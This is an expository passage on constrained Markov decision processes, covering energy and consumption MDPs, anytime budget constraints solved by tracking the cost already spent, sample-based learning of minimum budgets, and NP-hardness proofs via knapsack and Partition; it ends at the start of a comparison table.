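An energy MDP replaces the opponent in an energy game with chance. Chatterjee and Doyen show that this makes no difference when the energy level must stay non-negative with probability one. If an opponent can bring the level below zero, it can do so in finitely many transitions. Chance produces the same transitions with positive probability, which violates the constraint. Any algorithm for energy MDPs therefore also solves energy games, so the open question about energy games applies to energy MDPs too.

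A limit on the long-run average can be met with probability one even when no finite budget is certain to last. A machine that gains 2 units or loses 1 at each step, with equal chance, gains half a unit per step on average, and its long-run average is positive with probability one. But if it starts with 10 units, it falls below zero when its first 11 steps are all losses, which happens in one run out of 2,048. A larger starting reserve makes this rarer but never impossible, so the minimum budget is infinite for an endless run and 50 for a 50-step episode.

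Chatterjee and Doyen also consider agents that must keep returning to a target, such as a robot patrolling a checkpoint. In one of their examples, the agent first stays in its initial state for 20 steps to build up energy. It then tries to reach the target, and succeeds with probability 1/2 at a cost of 20. If it fails, it recharges 10 units and tries again. It reaches the target infinitely often with probability one, and its energy never drops below zero.

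To find such policies, Chatterjee and Doyen convert the MDP into a game. Wherever chance decides the next state, the opponent may choose the state or let the controller choose. The opponent can use its choices to look for a sequence that exhausts the energy, or it can always leave the choice to the controller, who must then show that the target remains within reach. An existing algorithm for such games solves the problem in time of order $E S^5 W$, where $E$ is the number of transitions. This is again pseudo-polynomial, so it is polynomial if no transition changes the energy level by more than 1.

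The models so far address only whether the agent can keep going. In *Optimizing the Expected Mean Payoff in Energy Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Kučera and Novotný (2016) give each transition a payoff as well as a change in energy, and look for the highest average payoff per step among policies that never run out of energy. They compute the minimum budget of each state with an algorithm for energy games, but finding the best average payoff is in general a harder problem.

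The algorithm works best on models with two properties. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and from any safe position it must be able to raise its energy reserve above any given level with probability one, without running out on the way. An optimal policy then exists. When the reserve is high, the agent follows a plan that gives the best average payoff among those that do not reduce energy on average. When the reserve becomes dangerously low, it switches to building the reserve up. In the simpler version of this policy, it returns to the profitable plan once the reserve is $S + 2S^2M$ above the danger level, where $S$ is the number of states and $M$ is the largest change in energy on any transition. For 10 states and $M = 5$, this margin is 1,010 units. The margin does not affect the average payoff, because with probability one the agent eventually follows the profitable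 plan for good.

Without both properties, there may be no optimal policy. In one example from Brázdil and colleagues, the agent can get as close as it likes to an average payoff of 5, but no policy reaches 5. The agent has to build up a larger reserve each time it returns to a certain state. Otherwise, with probability one, it will eventually reach a position where it is safe but can no longer raise its reserve without limit. If it increases the reserve too quickly, the time this takes brings the average payoff down to zero. An algorithm can still approximate the best value to within $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $M$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the model. But Brázdil and colleagues prove that even deciding whether the value is at least $x$ or at most $x - \varepsilon$ is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all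 of NP and is probably larger.

### Filling up at a station

Consumption MDPs replace the fixed energy gains with reload states, where the agent refills to capacity. The 2020 paper shows that this change makes a polynomial-time algorithm possible. It gives the proof for models in which every cycle consumes some energy, a mild restriction for machines that use power even when idle.

The algorithm first computes, for each state, the smallest amount of fuel with which the agent is certain to reach a reload state. It starts with zero at the reload states, which count as destinations, and infinity everywhere else. In each round, it picks the action that needs the least fuel in the worst case, as in the recursion for finite episodes. No sensible route to a reload state passes through the same state twice, so the figures settle after at most as many rounds as there are states. If the port in the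 earlier example is a reload state, the ship's figure becomes 1,000,000 as soon as the algorithm considers the crossing. Staying at sea never leads to a reload state, so the algorithm does not count through the million steps for which staying would use less fuel.

A station is useful only if the vehicle can get from there to another one. The algorithm therefore removes every reload state from which the vehicle cannot reach a reload state again on a full tank, and repeats the calculation without the removed states. Suppose a tank holds 10 units and two stations, A and B, are 6 units apart. A third station, C, is 2 units from a village, but the only road out of C leads to A and takes 12 units. At first the village's figure is 2. Once the algorithm removes C, the figure rises to 7, the distance from the village to A. Each repetition removes at least one station, so there are at most as many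 repetitions as stations.

All of this takes time polynomial in the number of digits of the capacity rather than in the capacity itself. The policy also needs little storage. The paper shows that a few fuel thresholds per state are enough, whereas a table with one action for every state and fuel level would grow in proportion to the capacity. In the paper's main example, the tank holds 20 units, and an agent in the initial state needs 2 units to survive. Trying to reach the target uses 5 units if the attempt succeeds, but a failed attempt and the return to a reload state take 10 units in total. The agent therefore tries for the target when it has at least 10 units and otherwise goes to refill.

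The paper tests the algorithm on a model of an electric vehicle in Manhattan, between 42nd and 116th Street. The reload states are intersections near real fast-charging stations, and the energy consumption on each stretch of road comes from travel-time data. The vehicle must never run out of charge and must keep returning to a set of 100 randomly chosen targets. The model has 7,378 states and 8,473 actions. Adding the charge level to the state, as a conventional method does, increases the number of states to 527,475 for a capacity of 95. The new algorithm's running time levelled off beyond that capacity, while the running time of just one part of the conventional method kept growing.

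A second test models a rover and a helicopter on Mars. The rover has unlimited energy, and the helicopter has to recharge at the rover. Both move on an $n \times n$ grid, which gives $n^4$ combined states. The algorithm solved a case with 160,000 states in at most seven minutes on a PC.

These tests show that the computation is fast enough for large models, but they do not measure how reliably a real vehicle would avoid running out of charge. In the Manhattan model, consumption on each stretch of road can take only three values, so the guarantee fails if a vehicle in a traffic jam uses more than the highest of them.

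### Learning the minimum budget from samples

The algorithms above start from a complete list of possible outcomes. Castellano and colleagues show how to compute minimum budgets when an agent has to discover the outcomes by sampling. Each step causes 0 or 1 unit of damage, and $\Delta$ is the budget for the whole run. Their recursion for the minimum budget of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$k(s,a) = \max_{s'\ \text{possible}} \Big[ d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a') \Big],$$

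where $d$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. Damage is never negative, so there is no need for the comparison with zero.

The equation has many solutions, because adding the same constant to every $k$ gives another one. The smallest solution is the correct one, and Castellano and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to it if started at 0 everywhere. A finite minimum budget cannot exceed the number of states, by the same argument that limits the figures in energy games, with $W = 1$. An implementation can therefore treat anything larger as infinite and stop after a polynomial number of rounds.

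If the transitions are unknown, the learner draws $N$ samples for each combination of state and action and records which outcomes occur. It doesn't need accurate frequencies, because the recursion uses only the list of possible outcomes. Let $\mu$ be the smallest probability of any outcome that can occur. The chance that $N$ samples all miss a particular outcome is at most $(1-\mu)^N$, and there are at most $2S^2A$ outcomes to find. Castellano and colleagues conclude that the list is complete with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

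$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{2S^2A}{\delta}.$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 1,429 samples for each state-action pair, or about 570,000 in total. Castellano and colleagues call this sample-efficient, comparing it with learning a nearly optimal policy, where the number of samples grows with the square of the required accuracy. But if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million, the learner needs more than 14 million samples for each pair. It also needs to know a lower bound on $\mu$ to decide when to stop.

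If the learner stops too early, its estimate of the minimum budget can be too low, which is dangerous, but never too high, because it treats outcomes it has not seen as impossible. The method also requires a sampler that can produce a transition from any state and action on request. A simulator can do this without harm, but a physical robot would have to cause damage to learn that it is possible, and the budget does not limit damage during sampling.

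The experiments use a single small problem. The agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves it where it is, or go right, which ends the episode. With $\Delta = 5$, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has exactly 5 units of damage. Under a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. With $c = 5$, one episode in six ends without damage and about one in three exceeds 5 units. In a second version, going left causes damage with probability 0.6. The policy with the strict budget goes left until the damage reaches 5 units, which takes at least 5 moves and 8.3 on average. These experiments illustrate the difference between the two constraints but do not test the sampling method on a problem where the damaging transitions are hard to find.

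Knowing the minimum budgets narrows the search for a good policy, since the learner can ignore every state whose minimum budget exceeds $\Delta$. McMahan and Zhu object that the search may still be inefficient in general, because finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a budget of 1 when costs can be any size. With binary damage and a budget of 1, the agent only has to track whether its reserve is 1 or 0. If costs can be fractions such as 0.137 or 0.052, the same budget allows an enormous number of different running costs. At each of them, the agent can tell from the minimum budget which actions remain safe, but not which safe action leads to the highest reward.

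## Exact solution by tracking the cost already spent

On the two-leg trip, the best speed for the second leg depends on how much fuel the vehicle used on the first, which the ordinary state does not record. McMahan and Zhu prove that an optimal policy generally must depend on the cost accumulated so far, but needs no other record of the past. They also prove that one can find such a policy by solving an unconstrained MDP.

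### Why the policy needs a memory

The two-step example from the argument about expectation constraints shows why a policy may need to remember the cost already spent. The first step costs $B$ or 0 with equal probability, and the second offers a reward of $x$ at a cost of $B$. A policy with no record of the first cost must buy the reward with the same probability $p$ in both cases. Its total cost is then $2B$ with probability $p/2$, so any positive $p$ breaks the budget in some episodes, and randomizing doesn't help. The policy is feasible only if $p = 0$, which gives it a value of 0, while the best policy that knows the first cost has a value of $x/2$. Since $x$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss from not knowing the first cost.

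McMahan and Zhu extend the example to longer episodes by placing these two steps anywhere in the episode and setting all other costs and rewards to zero. A policy that remembers every cost except the one at the first of these two steps still has a value of 0. In general, then, the agent must account for every past cost, but it can do this by storing a running total instead of each cost separately.

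The agent may need to remember how much it has spent when costs or transitions are random. If both are deterministic, it knows in advance how much it will have spent at each step, so a fixed list of actions is enough. If only the transitions are random, the agent can work out its running cost from the route it has taken, but not always from its current state, because routes with different costs can lead to the same state.

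Ignoring fuel consumption causes only a small loss on the two-leg trip. Without a gauge, the vehicle cannot go fast on both legs, since it might need 13 units. Its best option is to go slow and then fast, which has a value of 8, compared with 6 for going fast and then slow. A working fuel gauge raises the best value to 8.5, but only if it can be read before the second leg.

### Why the running cost is enough

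Suppose two episodes reach the same state at the same step with the same running cost, but by different routes. Future rewards, costs and transitions depend only on the current state and later actions, and both episodes have the same remaining budget. Any plan that keeps one within budget therefore keeps the other within budget, and earns the same expected future reward in both. The rewards collected so far may differ, but the agent can no longer change them, so the same plan is best for both episodes.

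This argument holds only for episodes that have stayed within budget so far. When costs can be negative, a cost of 14 followed by −6 gives the same running cost as a single cost of 8, but the first episode has already broken a budget of 10. McMahan and Zhu therefore restrict their proof to histories in which no action could have taken the running cost over the budget.

Storing the running cost takes far less memory than storing the full history. With one state and two actions, each of which costs 0 or 1 at random, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, different histories of 50 steps, but only 51 different running costs at the end of them.

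The same kind of memory is also enough in some related problems. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) considers constrained MDPs in which the agent does not know the exact transition probabilities and must allow for a set of possible models. It adds the remaining budget to the state and shows that an optimal policy needs no other memory. The remaining budget can become negative during an episode, so the paper's constraint is not an anytime constraint.

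### Building the augmented MDP

The augmented state is the ordinary state together with the running cost. McMahan and Zhu work forwards from the start of the episode and list only the augmented states that a cautious agent could reach, because pairing every state with every real number would give infinitely many.

The list for the first step contains only the pair $(s_0, 0)$, because the agent starts in state $s_0$ and has spent nothing. For every pair $(s, C)$ on a step's list, the algorithm finds the admissible actions, which are those with $C + c \le B$ for every possible cost $c$. For each admissible action, it adds the pair $(s', C + c)$ to the next step's list for every possible cost $c$ and next state $s'$. If two routes lead to the same pair, the pair appears only once. The algorithm repeats this until it has a list for the end of the episode.

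The states of the augmented MDP are these pairs, and its actions are the admissible actions. The rewards are unchanged. The cost and the next state are independent given the current state and action, so the probability of moving from $(s, C)$ to $(s', C + c)$ is the probability of the cost $c$ times the probability of the next state $s'$.

On the two-leg trip with 10 units of fuel, both speeds are admissible on the first leg because neither can use more than 8 units. The second list therefore contains running costs of 3, 4 and 8. The vehicle can choose either speed from 3 or 4, but it can only go slow from 8 because going fast could bring the total to 13. The running costs at the end of the trip are 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

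The lists are finite as long as each action has finitely many possible costs. If a cost can take any value in an interval, there may be infinitely many running costs after one step, and the exact method no longer works. Discounted costs over an endless run cause the same problem. The reduction to an ordinary MDP is still valid, but the number of pairs is infinite.

The algorithm needs only a different check to handle limits that change from step to step. An action at step $h$ is admissible if $L_h \le C + c \le U_h$ for every possible cost $c$. For an episode-end constraint, this check excludes nothing until the final step, so the lists also include pairs that an anytime constraint would rule out earlier.

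### Solving it backwards

Let $V_h(s, C)$ be the highest expected reward that an agent can still earn from step $h$ onwards if it is in state $s$ and has already spent $C$. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so $V_{H+1}(s, C) = 0$. For earlier steps, the value follows from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can come next:

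$$V_h(s,C) = \max_{a\ \text{admissible}} \Big[\, r_h(s,a) + \sum_{c,\,s'} \mathbb{P}(c \mid s,a)\, \mathbb{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s',\, C+c) \Big].$$

Here $r_h(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The equation is the usual one for an MDP without constraints, except that the maximum is taken only over the actions the budget allows.

For the two-leg trip, the calculation begins with the second leg.

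| Fuel used on leg 1 | Fast on leg 2 | Slow on leg 2 | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Total 8, reward 6 | Total 5, reward 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Total 9, reward 6 | Total 6, reward 1 | 6 |
| 8 | Total 13, not admissible | Total 10, reward 1 | 1 |

On the first leg, going slow earns 2 and leads to a running cost of 3, so its value is $2 + 6 = 8$. Going fast earns 5 and leads to a running cost of 4 or 8, so its value is

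$$5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 6 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 8.5 .$$

The best policy is to go fast on the first leg, then fast again if that leg used 4 units of fuel and slow if it used 8. The vehicle arrives having used 9 or 10 units. To follow the policy, it tracks the total fuel it has used and looks up the action for the current leg and total.

The forward pass can produce dead ends because it checks only an action's immediate cost. For example, if a vehicle with a tank of 9 units uses 8 on a fast first leg, it has 1 unit left and neither speed is admissible on the second leg.

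The backward pass gives such a pair a value of minus infinity, the usual convention for a maximum over no options. The value of going fast on the first leg is then

$$5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 6 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-\infty) = -\infty ,$$

and the vehicle goes slow instead, for a value of 8. The result would be the same if a fast first leg used 8 units only once in a million trips, because any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity. In this way an equation that averages over outcomes can enforce a constraint that must hold in every one of them. If the initial pair itself has a value of minus infinity, no policy is feasible.

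With a single budget, the dead ends are known in advance from the minimum budgets, but with several budgets they have to be found during the backward pass. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* describes a related technique in Sauté RL, a deep reinforcement learning method that sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget is exceeded.

No feasible policy does better than the solution of the augmented MDP. After any history that has stayed within budget, a feasible policy can give positive probability only to admissible actions. Its value is an average over those actions, so by induction backwards from the last step, it cannot exceed the maximum in the Bellman equation. The policy that the Bellman equation selects is also feasible in the original problem, because admissible actions lead only from pairs on one list to pairs on the next, and no pair on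 any list has a running cost above $B$. This policy achieves the value that the equation assigns to it, so the procedure solves the original problem.

### How the best value changes with the budget

Solving the two-leg trip for different amounts of fuel gives the following results.

| Budget $B$ | Best value | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Infeasible | None |
| 5 to just under 8 | 3 | Slow on both legs |
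| 8 to just under 10 | 8 | Slow, then fast |
| 10 to just under 13 | 8.5 | Fast, then fast if leg 1 used 4 units and slow if it used 8 |
| 13 or more | 11 | Fast on both legs |

The best value rises in jumps as the budget grows, because a deterministic policy is feasible exactly when the budget is at least its highest possible running cost. A vehicle with 7 units of fuel gains 5 in value from one more unit, but a vehicle with 8 gains nothing from one more and only 0.5 from two.

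A small change in a cost can have the same effect as a change in the budget. If a slow first leg used 3.01 units instead of 3, a vehicle with 8 units could no longer go fast on the second leg, and the best value would fall from 8 to 3. A small change in a reward can change the best value only slightly, because rewards do not affect which policies are feasible and the value of each policy is a weighted average of rewards.

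Because of the jumps, the standard method for expectation constraints does not work for anytime constraints. That method is linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Its variables are how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, and together they are called an occupation measure. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies.

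The method works because an agent can mix policies. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove for discounted problems that the best value under expectation constraints is a concave function of the limits. They show that, given the best policies for two different limits, some policy has exactly the average of their rewards and costs. On the two-leg trip, going slow on both legs uses 5 units and has value 3, while going slow and then fast uses 8 units and has value 8. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin uses 6.5 units on average and has value 5.5. Under an expectation constraint, the best value therefore rises in a straight line from 3 at a budget of 5 to 8 at a budget of 8.

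Under an anytime constraint, the coin toss still requires a budget of 8, because the vehicle may have to use 8 units and the constraint limits the highest possible cost, not the average. The best value of a linear program is always a concave function of the limits on the right-hand sides of its inequalities. Concavity would require a value of at least 5.5 at a budget of 6.5, but the best value there is 3. Therefore, no linear program with the budget as such a limit can reproduce the figures in the table.

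Paternain and colleagues also show that an expectation-constrained problem can be solved by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjusting the multiplier, provided that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare. This method fails for the anytime constraint too. Suppose the vehicle's reward is reduced by $\lambda$ per unit of fuel. Going fast on the second leg earns 5 more and uses 3 more units than going slow, so it is better if $\lambda$ is below 5/3 and worse if $\lambda$ is above 5/3, regardless of the fuel already used. At exactly 5/3, the two speeds are equally good on the second leg, but going slow is better on the first. No fixed $\lambda$ therefore produces the best policy with 10 units, which is to go fast on the first leg and adapt to the fuel already used on the second.

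Once the augmented MDP has been built and its dead ends removed, a linear program can solve it like any other finite MDP. The budget already determines which pairs and actions exist, so the program doesn't need a separate limit on the summed cost. McMahan and Zhu's conclusion that linear programming is impossible here is right only for a program over the original states and actions.

### Why a random policy has no advantage

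The Bellman equation produces a deterministic policy, which never chooses actions at random. McMahan and Zhu prove in their derandomisation lemma that for any random policy $\pi$, there is a deterministic policy $\pi'$ with at least the same value, whose running cost never exceeds the highest running cost possible under $\pi$. Considering only deterministic policies therefore does not lower the best value achievable within the budget.

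At each history, $\pi'$ takes an action that $\pi$ might take there, choosing one that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected later reward from following $\pi$ afterwards.

Since $\pi'$ takes only actions that $\pi$ might take, every history that can occur under $\pi'$ can also occur under $\pi$. So if no history under $\pi$ exceeds the budget, no history under $\pi'$ does either. This holds for any number of budgets.

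The statement about value follows by induction backwards from the end of the episode, where both policies have a value of 0. Suppose $\pi'$ does at least as well as $\pi$ from step $h+1$ onwards. At step $h$, the value of $\pi$ is a weighted average over the actions it might take, and $\pi'$ takes the best of those actions. A maximum is never below an average of the same numbers, so $\pi'$ also does at least as well from step $h$.

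The same construction can violate an expectation constraint. Under an expected budget of 10, the best policy on the two-leg trip goes fast on the first leg with probability 2/3 and always goes fast on the second, for a value of 10. Replacing the random choice with its better option means always going fast, which raises the average cost from 10 to 11. The best deterministic policy that satisfies the expectation constraint has a value of 8.5. Allowing random choices therefore raises the best achievable value by 1.5 under the expectation constraint, but does not raise it under the anytime constraint.

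### How much computation it takes

The cost diversity, $D$, is the largest number of different running costs on the list for any one step. It is 5 for the two-leg trip with 10 units, because the trip can end with five different totals. Each list contains at most $SD$ pairs of state and running cost, where $S$ is the number of states.

For each pair, the algorithm goes through $A$ actions, at most $n$ possible costs per action and at most $S$ next states. Over $H$ steps, both passes together therefore take time of order

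$$H S^2 A\, n\, D .$$

The finished policy is a table with one action for each pair at each step, and it takes space of order $HSD$. With $H = 50$ steps, $S = 100$ states, $A = 4$ actions, $n = 2$ costs per action and $D = 1{,}000$, the time bound is four billion operations. Finding the minimum budgets for a model of this size takes about two million. The recursion for minimum budgets keeps one number for each state, whereas the exact solution has to distinguish every amount the agent might have spent.

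Every factor except $D$ is part of the model's size, so the method is fast exactly when $D$ is moderate. If costs and budget are non-negative whole numbers, the running cost must be one of $0, 1, \dots, B$, so $D$ is at most $B + 1$. A budget of 1,000 is then easy to handle, but a budget of a billion may not be. $D$ depends more on how often the same totals recur than on how many decimal places the costs have. For example, if every action costs either 0 or 0.137, there are at most 51 possible running costs in 50 steps.

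McMahan and Zhu bound $D$ by the precision of the costs. Suppose one can write every cost as a whole number of some common smallest unit, using at most $k$ binary digits. Each cost is then at most $2^k - 1$ units in either direction. After $H$ steps, the running cost lies between $-H(2^k - 1)$ and $H(2^k - 1)$, so it can take fewer than $H\,2^{k+1}$ different values. With $d$ separate budgets the agent has to track $d$ running costs, and every combination of them may occur, which gives

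$$D \le H^d\, 2^{(k+1)d} .$$

For 50 steps and 8-bit costs, the bound is 25,600 with one budget and about 655 million with two. The bound can be far higher than the actual diversity of a particular problem. In the two-leg trip, fuel consumption of up to 8 units needs 4 bits, so the bound is 64, while the actual diversity is 5.

### Fixed-parameter tractability and real computers

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k)$ times a polynomial in the input size, where $k$ is a chosen parameter and the polynomial's exponents do not depend on $k$. The function $f$ can grow arbitrarily fast. For anytime constraints with a fixed number of budgets, $k$ is the precision of the costs in bits. With one budget, the bound above on the running time is proportional to $2^{k+1} H^2 S^2 A n$. Doubling the number of steps quadruples this bound, and each additional bit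 of precision doubles it.

If the number of bits $k$ grows only logarithmically with the model's size, $2^k$ and the total running time are polynomial in that size. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends the fixed-parameter approach to games with several agents.

McMahan and Zhu remark that all modern computers use fixed-precision numbers, so their algorithms take polynomial time on any real system. This is technically true, because $2^k$ is constant if $k$ is, but with 64-bit numbers and 50 steps, that constant makes the bound on $D$ about $2 \times 10^{21}$. They acknowledge that their methods can require prohibitive amounts of computation when $k$ or $d$ is large. In their own trial, the exact method took about a minute even on a problem with one state, two actions and 15 steps. The costs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so almost every choice of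 actions gave a different total, and the number of running costs doubled with each step, up to $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. Fixed precision did not limit this growth, because the computer can represent far more totals than 15 steps can produce.

Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can also cause errors. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program would reject a plan that spends 0.1 and then 0.2 from a budget of 0.3. Because the best value can jump with a small change in budget, this rounding error might lose most of the reward. Counting in whole numbers of a smallest unit, such as cents or millilitres, avoids the problem and makes $k$ easy to read off. For a vehicle that burns up to 60 litres per step, counting in millilitres takes 16 bits and counting in decilitres takes 10.

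The precision bound requires all costs to be measured in a common unit. Computers usually store a number as a few significant bits and a separate exponent. In that format, the costs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on need only one significant bit each, yet every selection of them has a different sum. If the agent can accept or decline one such cost at each of 50 steps and the budget is large enough, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible running costs at the end. In a common unit, the largest of the individual costs takes 50 bits, so the bound correctly allows for $2^{50}$ totals.

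### Learning the policy from experience

If the agent does not know the model, it can run a standard learning algorithm on the augmented MDP, keeping its own record of the running cost. McMahan and Zhu use BPI-UCBVI, an algorithm from Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*. It collects whole episodes, gives priority to actions about which it is still uncertain, and stops when it can output a policy whose value is within $\gamma$ of the best with probability at least $1 - \delta$. On the augmented MDP, the number of episodes it needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

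$$\frac{H^3 S A D}{\gamma^2}\, \log\frac{1}{\delta} .$$

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies this figure by only 2.3. The other factors have a larger effect. For the model with 50 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and $D = 1{,}000$, an accuracy of $\gamma = 1$ and a confidence of 95% give about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ episodes. This is a worst-case upper bound, and many problems should need fewer episodes, but it rules out applying the method directly to a physical vehicle.

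The factor $D$ appears because the algorithm treats each pair of state and running cost as a separate state. For example, it learns how a road behaves separately after 3 units of fuel and after 4, although the fuel already used does not affect the road. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* avoids this repetition in a problem with a limit on average cost. It adds the accumulated violation to the state, rounded to a grid of spacing $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ steps. With 10,000 steps, this grid has about four million points. Because the costs are known, the agent can calculate how the accumulated violation will change and only has to estimate the transitions between the original states. Sharing experience across running costs in this way would probably also remove most of the dependence on $D$ for anytime constraints with known costs, but McMahan and Zhu's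 bound does not use it.

BPI-UCBVI also leaves the agent free to make mistakes while it learns, since Ménard and colleagues judge only the final policy. An agent can restrict itself to admissible actions only if it already knows each action's highest possible cost. Even then, it can enter a dead end if it has not worked out the minimum budgets beforehand. The guarantee for BPI-UCBVI does not cover dead ends, because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a dead end has a value of minus infinity. McMahan and Zhu leave open how an agent can learn a feasible policy without exceeding the budget during learning.

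## Proofs that finding the best policy is computationally hard

The exact method is slow when many different running costs can occur. McMahan and Zhu prove that no exact method is fast on every problem, unless P = NP. They use reductions, which translate every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new problem, so that a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one quickly.

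### Packing a knapsack one step at a time

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is within a limit. Deciding whether any selection within the limit reaches a given value is NP-hard. Here is a small case with a weight limit of 10.

| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 |
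| 3 | 30 | 6 |
| 4 | 50 | 3 |

McMahan and Zhu turn a knapsack problem into an MDP with one state and one step per item. At each step the agent either takes the current item, earning its value and incurring its weight as a cost, or leaves it, earning and costing nothing. With a budget of 10, a deterministic policy is feasible exactly when the items it takes fit in the knapsack. Ten of the 16 possible selections fit, and the best is items 2 and 4, with a weight of 7 and a value of 90. An agent that took each item if it still fitted would take items 1 and 2, for a value of 50. Random policies can't do better than the best deterministic one, because derandomisation gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good.

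Theorem 1 in their paper states that the problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) even with one state, two actions, and costs and rewards that are fixed, non-negative whole numbers. The theorem also holds if the agent must choose all its actions in advance, because nothing happens during the episode that it could respond to.

The rewards and costs in this model change from step to step. If they stayed the same, a problem with one state and two actions would be easy, because only the number of times the agent takes each action would matter. But finding the best policy is still hard with fixed rewards and costs if there are more states than steps, because the state can then encode which item is on offer.

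This restricted problem is in NP. To prove that a value of 90 is possible, one can write down "leave, take, leave, take" and add up the weights and values. The same argument does not work when costs are random, because the best policy may need a separate action for each running cost. After 50 steps there can be $2^{50}$ running costs, so writing the policy down could take exponential space. Theorem 1 therefore does not show that the general problem is in NP.

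### Two budgets and the Partition problem

With one budget, the minimum budgets are enough to decide whether a feasible policy exists, but even this decision is NP-hard when there are two budgets. The proof uses the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

The numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 add up to 10. The MDP for these numbers has one state, six steps and two budgets of 5 each. At each step, the agent must charge the current number to one of the budgets. Because the charges and the budgets both total 10, the agent can stay within both budgets only by charging exactly 5 to each. One feasible policy charges 3, 1 and 1 to the first budget and 2, 2 and 1 to the second. Of the 64 possible sequences of choices, 10 are feasible.

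For the list 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, each budget is 8. No selection of these numbers adds up to 8, so no policy is feasible, even though the two budgets together add up to the total. An algorithm that could always find a feasible policy, or report that none exists, would therefore solve the Partition problem.

An agent that only checks whether each charge fits can still run out of room later. If the first six numbers came in the order 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, the agent could have charged 4 to one budget and 3 to the other after five steps, leaving no room in either for the 3. Before the last step, the agent needs 3 units left in the first budget or 3 in the second. Neither requirement is weaker than the other, so an algorithm working backwards would have to keep both, and the number of such alternatives can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

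A single resource causes the same difficulty if it has both a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the running cost must stay between 0 and 10. The agent first chooses which of the six numbers to incur as costs. It must then incur a cost of 5, followed by a cost of −10. If the chosen numbers add up to 5, the running cost goes from 5 to 10 and then to 0. If they add up to 6, it reaches 11, and if they add up to 4, it ends at −1. Only a total of 5 is feasible, so the agent again has to solve the Partition problem. A pump that shuts off when the tank is full avoids this difficulty, because extra fuel then never does any harm.

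### Why no guarantee on value is possible

Theorem 2 shows that when there are two or more constraints, even finding an approximately optimal feasible policy is NP-hard. This holds for any $\varepsilon > 0$, whether the policy's value must be at least $V^* - \varepsilon$ or greater than $(1-\varepsilon)V^*$, where $V^*$ is the best value.

To prove this, McMahan and Zhu add a reward of 1 at the last step of the Partition model. This gives every feasible policy a value of 1, while infeasible policies count as minus infinity. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best value would therefore have to find a feasible policy, which is computationally hard. The theorem applies only if the agent must never exceed either budget, so an algorithm that may exceed them slightly can avoid this hardness.

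The proof works only because the agent must charge every number to a budget. If the agent could give up at no cost, a feasible policy would be easy to find, but a good one could still be hard to find. Suppose giving up takes the agent to a second state, where it incurs no more costs and earns nothing, and the agent gets the reward of 1 only if it charges all the numbers. The best value is then 1 if an equal split exists and 0 otherwise, so an algorithm that guaranteed any fixed positive fraction of the best value would still solve the Partition problem.

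### Why expectation constraints are easier

Under an expectation constraint, the agent can do better on the knapsack example by choosing at random. It takes items 2 and 4, which weigh 7, and takes item 3 with probability 1/2. The expected weight is 10 and the expected value is 105, compared with 90 under the anytime constraint. In half of all episodes, the total weight is 13.

Taking an item with probability 1/2 has the same effect on the averages as taking half of it. Linear programming can solve problems with divisible items in polynomial time. In this example, the agent can take items in descending order of value per unit of weight until the expected budget runs out. The Partition example also becomes trivial, because an agent that tosses a coin for each number charges an average of 5 to each budget. The same method works for any list.

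This advantage disappears if the policy must be deterministic. In the knapsack model, a deterministic policy has the same total weight in every episode, so its average weight is its actual weight and the best value is again 90. The knapsack reduction therefore also proves that finding the best deterministic policy under an expectation constraint is NP-hard.

Feinberg had shown this for discounted problems in 2000 with a different proof. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that the search for the best deterministic policy under constraints includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once.

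A network of four points illustrates the connection. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same road out of each point. A visit to the starting point after $t$ steps counts as $0.9^t$ of a visit. The discounted number of visits is $1/(1-0.9^4)$, or about 2.91, if the agent returns every four steps, 3.69 if it returns every three, and 1 if it never returns. Suppose the agent maximises this number subject to a limit of $1/(1-0.9^4)$. A deterministic policy can reach the limit only if a round trip through all four points exists. A random policy can also reach it by mixing a shorter loop with a route that never returns, so reaching the limit with a random policy does not show that such a round trip exists.

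McMahan compares the difficulty of several constraints. The table combines his account with the results above.

| Constraint | Finding a feasible policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
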